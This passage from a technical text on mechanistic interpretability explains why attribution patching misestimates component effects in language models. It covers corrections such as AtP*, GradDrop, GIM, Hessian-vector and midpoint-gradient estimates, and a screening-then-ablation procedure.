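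Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that errors build up in the early layers because more nonlinear steps follow those layers, and that directional words push the model past some threshold. The models differ in several ways, including how the instruction reaches the layers that produce movements, so the cause is uncertain. Anyone who applies attribution patching to a new model needs to check it there, even if it worked well in a similar one.

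### Saturated attention

One common failure comes from how attention works. A head compares a *query* at the current position with a *key* at each position it can read from. A softmax turns the resulting *attention scores* into *attention weights* that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the *value* vectors from those positions.

If only one key changes, the weight on its token is

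1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x measures the token's score relative to the scores of all the others. This curve is nearly flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1.

Suppose that a head attends almost entirely to "six", with x = 6 and a weight of 0.998. The contrasting key lowers x by 8, to −2, which reduces the weight to 0.119, an actual change of −0.88. But the slope at x = 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −0.02, about 45 times too small. A head that attends so strongly to the closing time might well be the one that copies it, and attribution patching would rank it near the bottom of the list.

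The remedy in *AtP* is to compute the change in the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after:

Σₖ (new weightₖ − old weightₖ) · ∂M/∂weightₖ

For a change to a query, the new attention weights are calculated from the query in the contrasting prompt and the keys in the original prompt. For changes to keys, the obvious calculation would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but rearranging it reduces this to the square. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

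In the example, this gives the correct change in the weight, −0.88. The estimated effect on M is then exact if M changes in proportion to the weight, but still inaccurate if later layers respond nonlinearly. On one set of prompts for Pythia-12B, this correction fixed most of the cases where attribution patching had ranked an important attention component too low.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A small error can also greatly distort the estimated total effect when a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effects through later layers sum to −0.90, the total effect is 0.10. An estimate that overstates the indirect effects by 10% puts them at −0.99 and the total at 0.01, a tenth of its true value.

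A technique called *GradDrop* makes such components easier to find. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer of the model, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This has the same effect as holding the layer at its original output, so its reaction drops out of the estimate. GradDrop then takes the absolute values of the estimates, adds them up and divides by L − 1, where L is the number of layers. (It uses L − 1 because one of the passes drops the component's own layer and gives zero for the direct effect.)

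Suppose the reaction in the example comes from a single layer in a ten-layer model. The estimate is 1.00 when that layer is dropped, 0 when the component's own layer is dropped, and 0.01 in each of the other eight passes. The GradDrop score is 1.08/9 = 0.12, which is close to the true effect of 0.10 only by coincidence, since the same component in a forty-layer model would score about 0.035. GradDrop thus helps keep a component on the shortlist, but its scores don't measure effects and have no sign.

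Attribution patching with both GradDrop and the attention correction is called AtP\*. To check whether cancellation was the problem, the paper compares direct and total effects for the three neurons whose ranks GradDrop improved most noticeably. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, while the median ratio among neurons with a direct effect was 0.77. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation hid this neuron, its indirect effects must have offset one another.

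### Attention self-repair and GIM

Attention can also hide a component's effect when another component carries the same information. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens that both carry the closing time. Lowering one token's score moves weight to the other, so the head's output stays the same. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this *attention self-repair* in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

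They show why the gradient vanishes. If sⱼ is the attention weight on token j and gⱼ is the derivative of M with respect to that weight, the derivative with respect to the token's score is

sⱼ · Σₖ≠ⱼ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Two tokens with the same information have the same g, so the difference between their g values is zero. The remaining terms come from tokens with different information and are small if those tokens have little weight.

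Here the gradient correctly predicts that a single ablation has almost no effect, whereas for the saturated head above it missed a large effect. Edin and colleagues still count a near-zero score as an underestimate, because they want to know what would happen if several components were removed together. They compare the two tokens to a firing squad in which either soldier's shot is fatal.

Their method, *GIM* (Gradient Interaction Modifications), changes the backward pass in three ways:

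- **Higher temperature:** it recalculates the softmax with the attention scores divided by a number greater than 1, which spreads the weight more evenly.
- **Frozen normalisation:** it treats the normalisation's scale factor as a constant.
- **Divided gradients:** where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, it halves the gradient.

For the first change, suppose the weights are 0.495 on each of the two tokens and 0.01 on a third, whose value contributes nothing. The derivative for one of the first two scores is 0.495 × 0.01 = 0.005. Dividing the scores by 2 raises the third token's weight to about 0.07 and the derivative to about 0.016, which triples the estimate for the redundant token. There is no proof that the new estimate equals the effect of removing both tokens. Edin and colleagues say they chose the method because it approximated joint ablation well in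 experiments.

The second change deliberately removes a real source of self-repair from the estimate. This makes sense for measuring a component's contribution before the network compensates for its loss, but it moves the estimate further from the effect of an actual ablation.

Edin and colleagues explain the third change with the product (4X)(5X) = 20X². At X = 3 the product is 180 and its slope is 120, so the estimated drop from setting X to zero is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true drop. Halving the gradient corrects the estimate to 180, but this works only because the replacement value is zero. If X falls from 3 to 2, the true drop is 100, the ordinary estimate is 120, and the halved estimate is 60.

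Edin and colleagues report that GIM had the best results on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. That benchmark tests whole groups of connections, so it suits a method designed for joint removals.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, try to predict the effect of patching one component more accurately. By Taylor's theorem, the error of attribution patching is

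M(a + δ) − M(a) − ∇M(a) · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H contains the second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, not those of the training loss. If H changes at a rate of at most L₃ along the segment from a to a + δ, the remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, so it shrinks faster than the quadratic term as the patch gets smaller.

The correction adds the quadratic term to the estimate. For the product 20X² with X going from 3 to 0, the gradient estimate is −360 and the quadratic term is ½ × 40 × 9 = 180. Their sum is the exact change, −180.

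For a real network, software can compute the quadratic term without building H:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient ∇M, and keep the record of how it was computed.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with δ, which is a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass to differentiate this number with respect to the activation. The result is Hδ, a *Hessian-vector product*.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ and halve it.

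Zhang and Wang find that a less compute-intensive correction, based only on the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, doesn't work. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, depending on the model, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting with the local curvature gave errors of more than 750%, which is worse than no correction. Most of the nonlinearity comes from how later layers respond to the patch, and the neuron's own activation function contains no information about that.

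#### When one step is too large

The quadratic term describes the curvature at the starting point. If the patch is large, the curvature may change so much along the way that the correction overshoots. The multi-step version therefore divides the patch into K equal parts. It calculates a gradient and a quadratic term at the start of each part and adds up the results:

Σₖ [∇M(aₖ₋₁) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ₋₁)δ / (2K²)]

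where aₖ₋₁ is the activation at the start of part k. The limit on the error becomes L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), so doubling the number of steps divides it by four.

The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The task with names is the one with Mary and John, and in the task with facts, the model completes factual statements.

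| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run | 30.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run | 71.35 |
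| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run | 89.50 |

For Llama-3.1-8B on the task with names, the five-step correction cut the error by 82%. On the factual tasks it cut the error by only 6% to 21%, and in Pythia-410M a single step more than doubled the error. The benefit depends much more on the task than on model size.

Zhang and Wang tested GIM on 13 combinations of model and task, and it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of them. This is consistent with its good benchmark results. GIM raises the scores of components whose removal the network can compensate for, and the true effect of removing one such component is small.

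#### Comparison with integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, average the slope along the path from a to a + δ. When each method used ten backward passes, the five-step correction did better than integrated gradients on two of nine combinations and about equally well on the other seven. For the largest models, Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days of processor time per task, while the one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours.

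More steps don't always reduce the error of integrated gradients. On the difficult Pythia-410M task, the error was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.77% with about 40. This is surprising, because for a single component the average slope should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Much of the remaining error on this task may therefore come from something other than curvature, such as a difference between how the software computes the gradients and how it applies the patch. The same could be true of the factual tasks, where both methods leave an error of about 40% in Gemma-2-2B.

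#### The reliability score

The quadratic term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the linear estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M(a) · δ|)

For the product 20X², R is 180/360 = 0.5. A value near 1 means that curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

On Pythia-410M, a threshold of R > 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than 50%. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had such a large error. The score worked far better outside the quarter of components with the smallest effects, probably because a relative error means little when the true effect is close to zero.

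For example, one head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th because its estimate was 4.4 times too small. R was 1.32, so the score flagged the head, and the correction raised it to 12th place. If R is taken at face value, the corrected estimate is 2.32 times the original, or about half of the true effect.

#### What the correction costs

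Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components from the same backward pass, but the quadratic term needs a separate Hessian-vector product for each component, because a single product for all of them would mix in the interactions between components. Each correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes according to Zhang and Wang, while measuring the same effect exactly takes one forward pass.

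For an ordinary patch of one component, then, exact measurement seems to take less computation and be more accurate. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the components with high reliability scores gave 97% of the benefit for 28% of the computation. But R contains the same quadratic term as the one-step correction, so calculating R for every component already does nearly all the computation needed to correct them. The 28% figure seems to exclude this. R is more useful for components near the cut-off of a shortlist, or for deciding where to use the extra passes of a multi-step correction.

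### Why the midpoint is a better place for the gradient

Another way to remove the quadratic error is to take the gradient halfway through the patch instead of at its start. Let g(t) = M(a + tδ), so that t = 0 is the original run and t = 1 is the patched one. Expanding both ends around the midpoint gives

g(1) = g(½) + ½g′(½) + ⅛g″(½) + (1/48)g‴(½) + …

g(0) = g(½) − ½g′(½) + ⅛g″(½) − (1/48)g‴(½) + …

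When we subtract the second line from the first, the terms with g″ cancel:

g(1) − g(0) = g′(½) + (1/24)g‴(½) + …

The slope at the midpoint therefore gives the exact effect of an ablation for any quadratic function, without second derivatives. For 20X², the midpoint between 3 and 0 is 1.5, where the slope is 60, so the effect of ablating X from 3 to 0 is 3 × 60 = 180.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use midpoint gradients in *Whose Effect Is It?* to analyse patches of the residual stream. They also compare these gradients with the average of the slopes at the two ends, which has an error of about g‴/12, twice the size of the midpoint's error and opposite in sign. Adding one third of the end average to two thirds of the midpoint slope therefore cancels both errors and gives Simpson's rule for estimating an integral.

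These results hold only if the function is smooth. In the earlier model of a late backup, removing the main component lowers the output by 0.95. The slope is 2 at the intact end and 0.6 at both the midpoint and the ablated end.

| Estimate | 20X², X from 3 to 0 | Late backup |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the start | 360 | 2.00 |
| Average of the two end slopes | 180 | 1.30 |
| Slope at the midpoint | 180 | 0.60 |
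| Simpson's rule | 180 | 0.83 |
| Actual drop | 180 | 0.95 |

The midpoint estimate is now too small because the backup is already active at the midpoint. It's still closer to the true effect than the estimate from the starting slope.

The midpoint gradient has the same practical drawback as the quadratic correction. Each component has its own midpoint, so each one needs a separate run with that component half patched, and a full patch would take less computation. It is more useful for dividing the effect of one patch among many directions within the same activation, since a single midpoint gradient serves them all. The quadratic error doesn't cancel for the separate directions, though. If v is the part of δ along the chosen directions, the error includes

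½ vᵀH(v − δ)

This is zero for the full patch, where v = δ, but usually not for a part of it.

### Circuit-tracing graphs with frozen attention

*Circuit tracing* uses linear estimates to draw a graph of how a model produced one answer. The nodes are *features*, directions in the model's activations that ideally represent a recognisable concept. To find them, researchers replace the MLP layers with a substitute trained to reproduce the layers' outputs using features. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at their values for the prompt. Each active feature then contributes linearly to later ones, so the contributions add up, and each contribution becomes the weight of an edge in the graph.

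Freezing the attention weights leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends. The graph can include the information a head copied from "six", but not why the head attended to "six" rather than another word.

To check a graph, researchers suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model, let the later layers recompute, and compare the changes in later features and in the output with the graph's predictions. Repeating the intervention with frozen attention weights helps to locate errors. Suppose the graph predicts that suppressing a feature will lower a logit by 0.2. If the logit drops by 0.2 with frozen attention and by 1.0 without, the graph is accurate for the effects it covers, but most of the total effect comes from changes in the attention weights. If the logit drops by 0.6 with frozen attention, there must be another problem, such as a poor substitute for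 an MLP layer or a feature that switches on or off during the intervention.

Tanyel and Ayvaz froze attention in the same way to study directions trained to change a model's answer as much as possible. Many of these directions changed the answer more than replacing the whole activation did. At places in the network where the effect exceeded the maximum allowed by a first-order calculation, freezing the attention weights removed 85% of the effect. A linear account with frozen attention can therefore miss most of an effect, though the share missed may be much smaller for ordinary features, because these directions were trained to have large effects.

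### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

Exact measurements of some components can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that, on a single prompt, the errors of attribution patching tend to have the same sign for many neurons. Their method, Guided-AP, sorts the neurons in a layer by the size of their estimates and measures a small sample from every part of the list. It then adds the sample's median error to the estimates for all unmeasured neurons and uses the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

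The median is better than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.60, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.14, which would overcorrect nearly every neuron.

With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had an average error 17% to 26% lower than measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates, for the same running time. In a smaller comparison, it also had lower errors than the Hessian-vector corrections and integrated gradients at the settings tested. The sample used to calculate the shift has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks.

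Both approaches found almost all of the ten largest effects, so the correction mainly helps people who need accurate sizes for the many small effects.

Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in estimated average effects on a factual task by 75% to 79%, without any measurements on the new prompts. The same procedure raised the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the task with names, probably because components with large estimates were overrepresented in the earlier measurements.

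### From a screen to a measured result

These findings suggest a procedure in which gradients narrow down the candidates and exact patches decide between them:

1. **Screen every component.** Run attribution patching with a logit difference as the behaviour and recomputed attention weights for queries and keys. Average the absolute estimates over the prompt pairs.
2. **Flag doubtful scores.** Near the cut-off, add components with a high reliability score, and those with a much higher score under GradDrop than under plain attribution patching.
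3. **Ablate the finalists.** Patch each of them exactly, and report these measured effects instead of the estimates.
4. **Test the rest.** Patch a random sample of the components that the screen rejected.
5. **Remove groups.** Ablate several finalists together, along with any suspected backups.

In the earlier example with 10,000 components and 100 prompt pairs, measuring 200 finalists and a random sample of 100 others takes 30,000 forward passes, which is 3% of the number needed to measure every component. The screen takes a few hundred more.

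The fourth step is necessary because some failures can't be detected at the starting point. A component with a dormant backup, or one in a completely flat region, can have a quadratic term of zero, so its reliability score doesn't flag it. But a small sample can only rule out widespread failure. If none of the 100 sampled components has a large effect, up to about 3% of the rejected ones, or nearly 300 components, could still have one at the 95% confidence level.

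*AtP* describes a more sensitive check, which patches random subsets of the rejected components together. If each subset contains half of them, a component with a large effect will be in about half of the subsets, and the behaviour should differ between those subsets and the rest. The check can still fail if other components in the same subset offset its effect.

The group removals in the fifth step can reveal redundancy among shortlisted components, but fully redundant components may have scored too low to be shortlisted. GIM's scores are useful for finding such candidates, provided someone then removes them together and measures the result.
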